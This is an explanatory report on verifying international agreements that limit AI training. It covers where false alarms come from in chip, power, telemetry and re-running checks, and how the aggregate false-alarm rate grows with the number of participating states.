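# False alarms in AI restraint agreements as the number of parties grows

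## AI restraint agreements and the signals used to check them

An AI restraint agreement is a deal in which states commit to limiting some part of the development of advanced AI. Most proposals focus on training, when a developer runs very large amounts of data through a model to set its internal parameters. The usual measure is compute, the number of calculations that go into a training run. The main reason for starting with training, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), is that a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

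Proposals differ in how much they would forbid. Daley describes a deal between the United States and China under which each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and could carry out such a run only under monitoring. Development would continue, but each side would have warning of the other's large runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, go much further. They want a coalition led by the same two countries to restrict the scale of training, along with research they consider dangerous, until developers can build superintelligence without catastrophic risk. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that instead of permanently limiting the speed of development, states agree to slow or pause specified development steps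 when certain warning signs appear, such as an unusual jump in chip use or AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research. A ban on undeclared runs above a compute threshold is the simplest of these to picture, and the same logic applies to the others.

### Why the agreement has to enforce itself

No world government can punish a state for breaking a treaty the way a national regulator can fine a company or take it to court. An AI restraint agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party complies because it expects the others to respond to a breach in a way that would leave it worse off. A party is a state that has joined the agreement and accepts monitoring under it.

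A state considering a secret training run has to weigh the lead it would gain against the chance that the others would find out and what it would lose if they did, which might be their restraint or their trade. If the expected loss is larger than the gain, the state complies out of self-interest, and the parties don't have to trust each other. Wagman similarly argues that because perfect verification is impossible, the parties should try to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that compliance is the rational choice. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* says that without any checking, each signatory has an incentive to assume the worst of the others and cheat in turn.

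Daley acknowledges that this reasoning has limits. Verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. If a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state would have little reason to join, since no later response could undo that advantage. A response also comes too late to prevent anything if a monitor finds a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

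### Alarms in an agreement between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed not to carry out undeclared training runs above a certain amount of compute. They set up a joint technical secretariat, much like the one in Daley's proposal, which receives records of chip use from both states and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring data. Every quarter, the secretariat combines its evidence on each state into one number, where a higher number is more suspicious. This number is a compliance signal, the general term for any imperfect evidence about whether a party is keeping its commitments. The quarter is the review period, the time over which the secretariat gathers evidence and judges it together.

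Even if B is complying, its number will vary from quarter to quarter, because an inventory is out of date or a commercial data center has had a busy month. The later calculations assume that these errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which small errors are common and large ones rare. They also assume that a real violation would raise the number by three standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely the readings scatter. Both assumptions are for illustration, and real evidence about AI training may well be less regular.

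A and B now have to decide how high the number must go before they act on it. That level is the alarm threshold, and a signal that crosses it is an alarm. (The compute threshold is a separate thing. It sets how large a run a party may carry out without declaring it, while the alarm threshold sets how suspicious the evidence has to look before the other side acts.)

Two kinds of error are possible. A false alarm is an alarm about a party that is complying. The per-party false-alarm rate, α, is the chance that one complying party sets off an alarm in one review. A missed violation occurs when B cheats but its signal stays under the threshold. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a real violation sets off an alarm in one review, so the chance of missing it is 1 − d. With the same evidence, the two states can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Raising the threshold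 reduces false alarms but lets more violations through.

Setting the threshold takes political judgment as well as instruments. Daley recalls the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

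Suppose B's number crosses the threshold. The agreement may provide for consultation, meaning agreed steps of inquiry and explanation after an alarm and before any response. If B's explanation does not satisfy A, A has broadly two options. It can suspend its restraint and start training again, after which B has no reason to hold back either. This is a collective response, in which all parties suspend restraint regardless of who was suspected. Or A can keep its restraint and burden B alone, for instance by insisting on closer inspection or withdrawing access to A's market, both of which Daley lists as possible consequences. This is a targeted response, in which the burden falls only on the suspected party. In practice the distinction is less clear, since closing a market usually also hurts the state that closes it.

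If B was complying, the result is a spurious crisis, a suspension or confrontation set off by a false alarm. When the threat of a response works, nobody cheats, so every alarm is false. A must still be willing to respond to alarms, because B could cheat safely if A let them pass.

### More parties, and why there would be more

When an agreement grows from two complying states to ten, the secretariat reads ten numbers every quarter instead of two, and any of them can cross the alarm threshold by accident. The aggregate false-alarm rate is the chance that at least one complying party sets off an alarm in a stated period. It rises with every state that joins, even though each state is monitored as accurately as before. Under a collective response, one false alarm about even the smallest member is enough to end restraint by all ten. The agreement can then fail without anyone cheating, and this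 becomes more likely as it gains the members that were supposed to strengthen it. The parties could compensate by raising the alarm threshold, but that would make it easier for each of them to cheat.

Daley analyzes a two-state agreement for simplicity but does not expect the United States and China to avoid the difficulty in practice by keeping the deal to themselves, because a real regime would depend on other states that host the relevant chips, cloud services and distributed training capacity. Compute is easy to rent across borders, so an American or Chinese developer could carry out a forbidden run in a third country's data centers, or split it among several countries so that each portion looked harmless. Adding up the portions and identifying the developer would require records from every place where a portion ran.

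Governments already treat offshore computing as a way around controls. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes a US Commerce Department rule, issued in November 2026, that would require licenses for advanced American AI chips for data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It is meant to keep China and other US adversaries from using American-designed processors outside their borders. The rule is an export control, not a restraint measure, but it gives some idea of which countries a restraint agreement would have to consider. Adding those five to the United States and China makes seven.

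Records from a data center abroad would be of much use to both powers only if the host country's own law required the operator to provide them, which is how Daley's proposal treats laboratories and cloud providers. If the two powers instead policed their own companies abroad, Beijing would have to take Washington's word for what American firms were doing in a Malaysian data center. The licensing rule is a step toward that arrangement, but it reaches only American technology. Requiring records under the host's law puts the host itself under monitoring. The host may have no advanced AI developer and little temptation to cheat, but its signal is still subject to error, so it adds to the false alarms.

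Some states might want to join to help verify the agreement. The Lowy Institute article argues that Australia should help build the verification system because it has no leading AI laboratory of its own to favor, and so has less reason than most states to go easy on a suspect or steal secrets during an inspection. The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see a US ally as neutral. Australia also has 160 data centers, with 90 more in development. If it joined as a verifier, the other parties would presumably want to know what was running in them.

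### The position in December 2026

There appears to be no binding multilateral agreement to limit AI development. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no ceiling on training. *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives*, which the U.S. Department of Commerce published in September 2026, are voluntary and cover topics such as workforce training and AI adoption.

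After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*) and an AI dialogue planned for November. These steps are still far from a limit on AI development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes regulation that would control or stifle the technology. Xi Jinping, meeting Trump the same day, asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Xinhua account mentions no specific limit and no way of checking one.

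Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of these limits training, but the incident reports and independent checks would produce the sort of evidence that a later limit would need. An agreement across the G20 would have about twenty parties from the start. Chatham House's *How the UK should push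 for safer AI* (2026) says that Britain needs the United States and China on board, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen make American support for anything binding look unlikely for now.

Work on verification is further along than the diplomacy. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation on AI safety, published a paper on how the United States and China might verify each other's commitments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn general goals for AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

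That caution applies to all results derived from α and d, because any figures for a real AI agreement are still guesses. Daley wants governments, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to start joint trials now, before negotiating positions harden, to find out what candidate systems can detect, how quickly, and what secrets they leak. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas later used in the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its work took two decades, far longer than Daley thinks AI negotiators have.

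## Where false alarms in AI monitoring come from

A false alarm starts when monitors find a mismatch with what a state has declared, and the mismatch has an innocent cause. These causes vary a good deal by monitoring method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six largely independent methods, which it calls layers. Three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, taps on the links between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could get around them.

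The verifier, such as the joint secretariat in the earlier example, tries to confirm that the declared work on AI chips was what the state claimed and that nobody ran anything large without declaring it. The working paper draws on earlier literature, 18 expert interviews and the team's own analysis, so on most layers it offers reasoning about how an honest party might come under suspicion rather than measurements of how often one would. No restraint agreement is in force, so there is no operating record either. Experiments published since late 2025 have quantified three parts of the problem: converting power readings into computation, telling training apart from other work, and re-running a model to check its output.

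### Chip records and network taps

In the on-chip layer, AI chips would log their own work and sign the log cryptographically. A signed certificate could confirm, for example, that a developer trained a certain model with the code and data it declared. Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually have the smallest margin of error, because the other hardware methods have to infer a chip's activity from outside.

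False alarms would probably come from gaps in the records. One design has each chip store a running count of the certificates it has issued, so that a state can't quietly delete any. An honest operator that lost some certificates in a storage failure would also fail this check. Another design keeps the records in the memory of chips that must never lose power, so an ordinary power cut would presumably erase them. How often such losses would happen is unknown, and current chips are poorly suited to measuring it. Saleh K. (2026) notes in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that they expose little trusted telemetry (automatic readings of their own activity), and Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to defeat the security features that do exist.

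A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that the verifier can compare the traffic with the declared work. Sampling is necessary because the full traffic at one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds at most. The verifier can't read encrypted traffic between chips, whether a company encrypts it to protect its cloud customers or to hide a training run. Operators could disclose their keys within a closed system or leave the encryption off in normal operation, though a security-minded company may not like leaving it off. The verifier would also need software that can work out from low-level chip instructions which program was running. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, and nobody can measure the software's error rate until it exists.

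### Power readings and compute accounting

Power meters are much simpler devices, and a verifier could add them to existing data centers. Their readings feed into compute accounting, which compares the total computation that a data center's chips performed with the total that its declared work explains. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the steps. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run to have taken place. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.)

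A meter measures energy, but the agreement limits operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up a training run. The verifier estimates the number of operations by dividing the measured energy by an assumed energy per operation. If the assumed figure is too high, the estimate will be too low, and a state could hide extra work. The cautious choice is therefore to assume efficient chips. An honest operator with less efficient chips will then appear to have performed more operations than it declared, and it cannot account for the difference because the extra operations never took place.

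Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much the energy per operation varies on Nvidia's A100 chip. They ran matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in AI work, in 60 combinations of number format, memory placement and input data. With 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending almost entirely on the values being multiplied.

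Suppose an operator declares 10²⁴ operations in a quarter and runs them at the high-energy end of that range, 2.19 picojoules each. Ignoring overhead, its chips use 2.19 × 10¹² joules, or about 608 megawatt-hours. A verifier that assumes 1.10 picojoules per operation will estimate 1.99 × 10²⁴ operations. Almost half of the estimated computation will appear undeclared, even though the operator's declaration was complete.

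Kimpson and colleagues chose artificial inputs, including all zeros, to find the limits, so the twofold range is an extreme case rather than the typical error of an honest operator. The full range could be wider than they measured, because they could not vary the chip's clock speed, which they estimate would add a factor of about 1.5. Energy per operation also varied about 25-fold across number formats, so the verifier would need to know the format. Even an idle chip's power draw ranged from 63 watts before a program had loaded to 96 watts just after a heavy job.

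They also ran pairs of programs that used the same total energy. One program in each pair did honest work on energy-hungry data. The other did the same work on data that needed less energy, plus hidden computation that took up to 41% of the chip's capacity. A verifier with only the meter reading could not tell which of the two a state had run.

The verifier could reduce the error by re-running the declared work on its own chips and measuring the energy they use. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy measurements from chips of the same model agreed to within 2–3%. But the verifier would have to know the clock speed the operator had used, and no method of observing it is ready for deployment. Small percentage errors also matter more in countries with many chips. Three percent of a million chips is 30,000, and Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of chips for several months as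 large-scale. An honest error in a big country's accounts could therefore be as large as a forbidden run.

The verifier could instead do the accounting in chip-hours, dividing the declared operations by the number a chip should manage in an hour. This again requires an assumption about efficiency. Training programs commonly reach about half of a chip's theoretical peak speed. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator manages only 35%, the declared operations account for 70% of the chip-hours and the other 30% look like hidden work. The operator may have given up throughput to answer users quickly, or recomputed intermediate results to save memory, which takes chip time without adding to the declared total. Or its engineers may be less experienced, which seems most likely in states that join because they host data centers and not because they build advanced AI. Baker and colleagues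 suggest using a realistic benchmark instead of a theoretical one and giving operators technical help to reach it. They acknowledge that this help would be a form of technology transfer, which could make it politically difficult.

### Telling training from other work

If an agreement restricts only training, the verifier may not need to count every operation. It could try to recognize training from the pattern of chip activity and ignore non-AI work and inference (running a finished model to answer users).

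Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine chip models. They used these readings to build a classifier that separated ML training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On runs left out of its training data, it wrongly labeled 3.06% of the other work as ML training.

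That figure can't be used directly as α. The classifier works on 30-second stretches of readings, and each chip produces about 260,000 of those in a quarter, so raising an alarm at every hit would mean thousands of alarms per chip. A verifier would presumably look instead for hits that persist or that appear on many chips at once. That would make scattered errors easy to discount, but an unusual, legitimate program that resembles training every time it runs would keep producing hits for as long as the operator used it. The threshold is also adjustable, and Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false positives than a cloud company that doesn't want to flag its customers.

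The classifier did worse when trained on one chip model and tested on another, especially when the training data came from a consumer chip. It worked almost perfectly when trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, but Nvidia made all nine. A state that relies on chips of its own design might face more false alarms than the other parties until the verifier has collected data from those chips.

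These readings come from the chip itself, so the operator might tamper with them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids this by using a current probe clamped around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, the paper's classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models held out of its training data. The errors include training classified as something else, so only some of them would be false alarms. The test also used one chip in a laboratory, a much simpler setting than a data center where thousands of chips share power and cooling.

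Non-AI work also complicates compute accounting, since AI chips are useful for physics simulations and drug design. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other chips, developing a separate check for each kind of program, or classifying the work from its code or data movements. The verifier could simply inspect work that is not sensitive. But a government laboratory that runs secret military simulations on AI chips might comply fully with an AI agreement and still refuse to show anyone what it was running.

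### Re-running declared work

The verifier can check a declaration more directly by asking for the program, the data and some intermediate results, then repeating a random part of the work on its own computers. An exact match would be reassuring, but with AI programs an honest operator often can't provide one.

The main reason is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips do many additions in parallel, and the order can depend on how many other requests they are handling. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that even the same hardware can give different results if its low-level schedule changes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model,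 given the same input 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates small differences. The operator and the verifier use the same random seed, which fixes the model's random choices, and the verifier predicts each token, or fragment of text, that the model should have produced. More than 98% of tokens match. The verifier scores the remaining mismatches over a large batch and flags the batch if the score is higher than honest operators' computers normally produce. When they pooled honest results from two kinds of chip, the normal range widened and the smallest deviation they tested became harder to detect. They report results at a false-positive rate of 1%, but they chose that rate when setting the threshold, so it doesn't show how often honest operators would be wrongly flagged in practice.

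Operators could also make their outputs more repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text at normal speed, checking it, and going back to redo it wherever the check finds a mismatch. Baker and colleagues think exact replication of inference is feasible if operators record their random seeds, keep the same requests grouped together and use whole-number arithmetic. Record-keeping would then become the weak point, because some AI companies offer customers the option of having none of their data kept, and a company that honors it has nothing for the verifier to re-run.

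Training is harder to check, because two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points produce different but equally valid models. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, therefore repeats only short stretches from a recorded starting point and allows some tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, it would reject honest runs. The verifier might also look for signs of a forged record, such as sudden jumps in the model's parameters, or performance that departs from the usual trend for the amount of computation. Baker and colleagues concede that such trends are imprecise. An honest developer with a new training method could easily depart from them.

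### People, intelligence and satellite images

A whistleblower program would let employees compare their employer's declarations with what they know and privately report discrepancies. Employees could still report an honest laboratory if they knew about one part of a project but not about the declaration that covers it. Financial rewards could encourage false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can confirm the report independently. Large projects have many potential informants. Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors. If one in a thousand honest employees made a mistaken report each year (an invented figure), a project of that size would produce about one a year.

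In staff interviews, the verifier looks for inconsistencies between accounts, but honest people misremember dates and may sound evasive when a question comes close to a trade secret. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Both judgments are about detecting violations, not about how often these methods would implicate an honest laboratory.

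National intelligence agencies could monitor compliance through human sources, intercepted communications and hacking, without the suspected state's cooperation. But that state may never see the evidence against it, which makes a misreading hard to correct. Baker and colleagues expect that states with weak agencies could rely on the American or Chinese ones. Several parties could then adopt the same mistaken assessment.

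Satellite images, including infrared ones, can help to locate undeclared data centers. They show buildings and heat, but little about whether there are computers inside or what those computers are doing. An ordinary data center or a factory with a large power supply might look suspicious from above, and a country building as many data centers as Australia would have many such sites. Baker and colleagues propose combining the images with inspections of suspect sites. Laboratory tests can't easily measure the false-alarm rate of any of these methods, because the rate depends heavily on how people behave once an agreement gives them reasons to talk or to keep quiet.

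### Errors that repeat and errors that states share

Some of these errors are random and push a reading up one quarter and down the next, like noise in a power meter. Others are systematic and push it in the same direction every time. For example, an operator that always runs its chips inefficiently will appear to have done more computation than it did.

The bell curve in the running example describes only random errors. Suppose the alarm threshold gives a complying party with unbiased readings a 1% chance of a false alarm each quarter. If another complying party's readings run one standard deviation too high, its chance is about 9%, and at two standard deviations it is about 37%. The party with biased readings faces this higher chance every quarter until someone finds the cause. Gathering evidence over a longer period would average out the meter noise but would not reduce the bias.

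It also matters whether an error affects one state or all of them. Errors caused by inefficient engineers, domestically made chips or secret simulations mostly affect one state. Weather is also a local cause to some extent. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's report that its chips' speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it was training Llama 3. Shared errors come from things the parties have in common, such as a sensor with a calibration fault or a classifier that mistakes a new and popular kind of inference for training. These errors can cause several false alarms in the same quarter, which changes the total risk to the agreement.

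Some good security practices make shared errors more likely. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use identical monitoring devices, which they would inspect together so that nobody could hide a spying function in them. Any accidental flaw in the design would then affect every party. Letting each state build its own devices would avoid this but make the devices much harder to trust.

If a warning from any one of the six layers were enough for an alarm, an honest party would have six chances of a false alarm in every review. The secretariat could require support from a second layer, so that a bad power estimate would trigger an alarm only if, say, a whistleblower was also mistaken. But the layers are not entirely separate sources of error. Compute accounting and re-running both start from the same declaration, so a careless declaration could fail both checks.

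Errors shared by several parties are easier to recognize than errors that affect only one. If the readings for seven parties all rise in the quarter after a software update, the update is a more likely cause than seven secret training runs. If only one party's readings rise, the secretariat can't tell from the numbers whether that party is cheating or has hired less skilled engineers.

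## How the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of parties

Suppose the secretariat has set its threshold so that a complying party has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm each quarter. That is probably tolerable in an agreement between two states. Whether it is tolerable for ten or twenty depends on how their separate chances combine, and research on AI verification offers little help with this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement mechanisms, stops at detection and lists mutual verification between states as something it does not model. Statisticians, drug regulators and people who check groundwater for leaks have dealt with the same arithmetic for decades, so most of what follows draws on their work.

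### The basic formula

A complying party stays below the alarm threshold with probability 1 − α. Assume for now that the parties' errors are independent, so that a bad reading for one makes a bad reading for another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all n parties stay below the threshold is then 1 − α multiplied by itself n times. In every other case at least one of them sets off an alarm, so

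aggregate false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − α)^n

With two parties and α = 5%, the chance of a quarter with no false alarm is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the chance of at least one is 9.75%. The US Food and Drug Administration gives drug companies a similar example, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. A company that tests a useless drug on two independent outcomes, each at the 5% level, has about a 10% chance of a positive result on at least one.

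Adding the parties' rates gives nα, which is 10% for two parties at α = 5%. This is slightly too high because it double-counts the 0.25% of quarters in which both parties set off an alarm. With ten parties at α = 1%, the sum is 10% and the exact figure is 9.6%, a negligible difference. With twenty parties at α = 5%, the sum is 100% and the exact figure is 64%, so the sum is a good approximation only when nα is small.

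| Parties | Chance per quarter, α = 5% | Average wait, α = 5% | Chance per quarter, α = 1% | Average wait, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.6 years | 2% | 12.6 years |
| 5 | 23% | 1.1 years | 5% | 5.1 years |
| 10 | 40% | 7 months | 10% | 2.6 years |
| 20 | 64% | 5 months | 18% | 1.4 years |
| 50 | 92% | 3 months | 39% | 8 months |

The average wait is the average number of quarters up to and including the first with a false alarm. If each quarter has a false alarm with probability A, then over a very long period a fraction A of quarters will have one, so the average wait is 1/A quarters. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* applies this rule to statistical process control, a method of watching a stable process for unusual changes. With limits three standard deviations either side of the average, about one point in 370 falls outside by chance. An agreement with ten parties, each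 giving one reading a quarter, would produce 370 readings in 37 quarters, a little over nine years.

The average wait for a first false alarm is longer than the typical wait, because a few agreements would by chance go many years without one. With ten parties and α = 1%, the average is about ten and a half quarters, but the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% in the seventh quarter.

### The running example

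The running example has one signal per party per quarter and normally distributed errors. If the secretariat sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above a party's usual reading, α is 1%. A violation raises the signal by three standard deviations, so it goes unnoticed only if that quarter's error lowers the reading by more than 0.67 standard deviations. This happens about 25% of the time, so d is about 75%. A threshold of 1.64 standard deviations would give α = 5% and d = 91%. From here on, the standard case is ten parties with α = 1%.

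These figures make the secretariat's task look a little easier than it is. *Type I and II Error Associated with Verification and Confirmation Measurements*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper for people who safeguard nuclear material, discusses three common assumptions behind such tests, namely that the variance is known, that any bias is fixed, and that the measurements follow a normal distribution. The running example relies on all three and sets the bias to zero.

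The assumption that the variance is known is probably the hardest to justify for a new agreement. The US Environmental Protection Agency analyzes a very similar test in its 2009 guidance on detecting leaks from waste sites into groundwater. The test compares a new measurement with a limit that clean water would exceed 1% of the time. Its chance of catching a rise of three standard deviations is about 54%, rather than the 75% it would be if the normal level and spread were known, because the test has to estimate both from only ten earlier measurements. An AI secretariat would need two and a half years to collect ten quarterly signals from one party, and would have to assume that the party was complying throughout.

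A secretariat that ignored this problem would get more false alarms rather than fewer detections. If it estimated the average and the spread from ten quarters and used the textbook threshold of 2.33, the true α would be about 2.7%. Ten parties would then have a 24% chance of a false alarm each quarter instead of 10%.

### More indicators and more reviews

So far each party has had one chance per quarter to look guilty. If the secretariat instead tests k indicators for each party, any of which can set off an alarm alone, and carries out T reviews a year, the number of chances is n × k × T. With independent errors the annual rate becomes

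1 − (1 − α)^(n × k × T)

where α is now the rate for a single indicator. The EPA counts in the same way, multiplying the number of substances by the number of wells and the number of evaluations a year. Five substances in ten wells, evaluated twice a year, make 100 tests. ASTM (2017), a standards organization, points out that an operator with many wells may make hundreds of comparisons each time it monitors them, and sometimes a thousand or more. At 500 comparisons and a 1% rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

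In the standard case, the secretariat tests one signal for each of ten parties at four reviews a year. That makes 40 tests a year and a 33% annual chance of a false alarm. If it tested the six verification layers of Baker and colleagues separately, each with a 1% error rate, there would be 240 tests a year and a 91% chance. Extra years add tests just as extra signals do. Even with one signal per party, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years is 55% for two parties and 98% for ten.

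The EPA suggests limiting the chance of a false alarm across a whole site to 10% a year and dividing that allowance among the tests. It acknowledges that the chance will be higher over a five- or ten-year permit. By the same formula, it is 41% over five years and 65% over ten. The EPA accepts this, in part because its rules let an operator show that an alarm was false.

The EPA guidance also warns that a longer list of indicators does not necessarily make monitoring more powerful. Each added indicator uses up some of the false-alarm allowance, which makes every test less sensitive. Some add little new information, because chemicals from one leak tend to turn up together. The EPA therefore suggests formally testing two or three chemicals from each related group and continuing to record the others. In AI monitoring, compute accounting and re-running are a similar pair because they share a declaration.

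An agreement can add measurements without adding tests. Baker and colleagues expect measuring power more finely, down to the individual chip, to leave smaller errors than using one meter for a whole data center, although it may require changes to the servers. The extra meters help if the secretariat adds their readings into a single total and tests only that. But if each meter can set off an alarm on its own, a country with a million metered chips has a million chances of a false alarm.

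Among a million chips, even very rare faults become routine. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found random memory errors at rates of at most about one or about thirty per billion hours of a device's operation. A million chips run for roughly 2.2 billion hours in a quarter, so at those rates they would have between two and 66 errors. An error that spoiled a re-run result would look like a mismatch, so Baker and colleagues recommend repeating any computation that shows a large discrepancy.

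The annual figures also hold only if errors are independent from one quarter to the next. A party whose accounts are always slightly off will tend to set off repeated alarms, so the alarms fall in fewer years. In the extreme case, where each party's error stays the same all year, four reviews are no riskier than one and the annual chance for ten parties is 9.6% instead of 33%, but a party that sets off a false alarm is under suspicion in all four quarters.

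### Parties with different error rates

Real parties would not all have the same α. If party 1 has the rate α₁, party 2 the rate α₂ and so on, the chance of a quiet quarter is the product of their separate chances, and the aggregate rate is

1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ)

Suppose two large AI powers each have a 3% chance of a false alarm per quarter, while eight countries that host some data centers each have a 0.25% chance. The two powers alone produce a false alarm in 5.9% of quarters, and all ten parties together in 7.8%. Adding the eight countries therefore makes the membership five times as large but raises the risk by only about a third. When the individual rates are small, the total risk is close to their sum, and the number of parties alone is a poor guide to it.

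Whether hosts have such low rates depends on how the secretariat sets its thresholds. Suppose the errors in honest accounts have a standard deviation of 1% of a country's chips. For a country with a million chips, that is 10,000 chips, so a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 23,000 unexplained chips. For a country with 100,000 chips, the standard deviation is 1,000 chips. The secretariat could set a lower threshold there, at 5,000 unexplained chips, and an honest error would still cross it less than once in three million reviews.

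But if the secretariat set every country's alarm threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, 2,330 unexplained chips would trigger an alarm in the smaller country. That country would then add as much risk of a false alarm as the larger one, and the runs caught this way may be too small to matter. So states with little to monitor add little to the total risk only if the agreement bases the threshold on the amount of computation that would be dangerous.

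One badly measured party can account for most of the chance of a false alarm. If nine parties have the standard 1% false-alarm rate and the tenth's readings run two standard deviations too high, the tenth's rate rises to 37% and the aggregate rate rises from 10% to 43%. Finding and correcting that party's bias would lower the aggregate rate far more than excluding several well-measured members.

### Errors that several parties share

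The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent across parties, because parties may use the same sensors, software and classifiers. If they shared every error, all ten signals would cross the threshold together or not at all, and the aggregate false-alarm rate would be α, or 1%, regardless of the number of parties.

The chance of at least one false alarm can be no higher than nα, which is 10% in the standard case. It reaches that maximum only if two parties never set off false alarms in the same quarter, which would take errors that push parties in opposite directions. For instance, if records credit a shipment of chips to the wrong country, one state appears to have unexplained chips and another appears to have too few. With ten parties, this would make hardly any difference, since independent errors already give 9.6%. With fifty, the maximum is 50%, compared with 39% for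 independent errors.

Errors that are partly shared fall between α and the independent figure. Dey and Bhandari (2021), in *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal*, give a formula for this case. (FWER is the familywise error rate, the statistical name for the aggregate false-alarm rate.) Each party's error is the sum of a component common to all parties and a component of its own. The correlation ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the common component, so ρ = 0 means independent errors and ρ = 1 identical ones. For a threshold of c standard deviations, the aggregate rate is

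1 − E[Φ((c − √ρ × Z) / √(1 − ρ))^n]

Here Z is the common component scaled to a standard deviation of one, Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and E is the average over all values of Z, weighted by how often each occurs. For any given Z, the remaining errors are independent, so the basic formula applies.

In the standard case, ρ = 0.5. In a quarter when the common component is zero, the chance of at least one false alarm among the ten parties is 0.5%. The chance rises to about 10% when the common component is one standard deviation too high, and to 65% when it is two. Averaged over the normal distribution of the common component, the chance is 6.7%. Making half of the variance common to all parties therefore removes only about a third of the risk.

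For other correlations the formula gives 8.7% at ρ = 0.2 and 4.0% at ρ = 0.8, so the rate falls slowly as the correlation rises from zero and fastest when errors are nearly identical. *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal* (Das and Bhandari, 2020) found the same shape in simulations with few tests. It also found that the shape reverses when there are many tests, but an agreement between states would presumably stay small.

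Dey and Bhandari's result that shared errors make the chance of a false alarm vanish in a large group applies to thresholds that rise with the number of tests, so that the sum of the individual rates stays fixed. If the threshold stays at 2.33 standard deviations, the aggregate rate keeps rising toward 100% as parties join, unless their errors are identical. A theorem they borrow from the mathematician David Slepian is more useful here. It shows that for normally distributed signals, raising the correlation between any of the parties never lowers the chance that nobody sets off an alarm. The formula for independent errors therefore gives a safe upper estimate of the aggregate rate wherever errors are positively correlated, as they would be with shared equipment.

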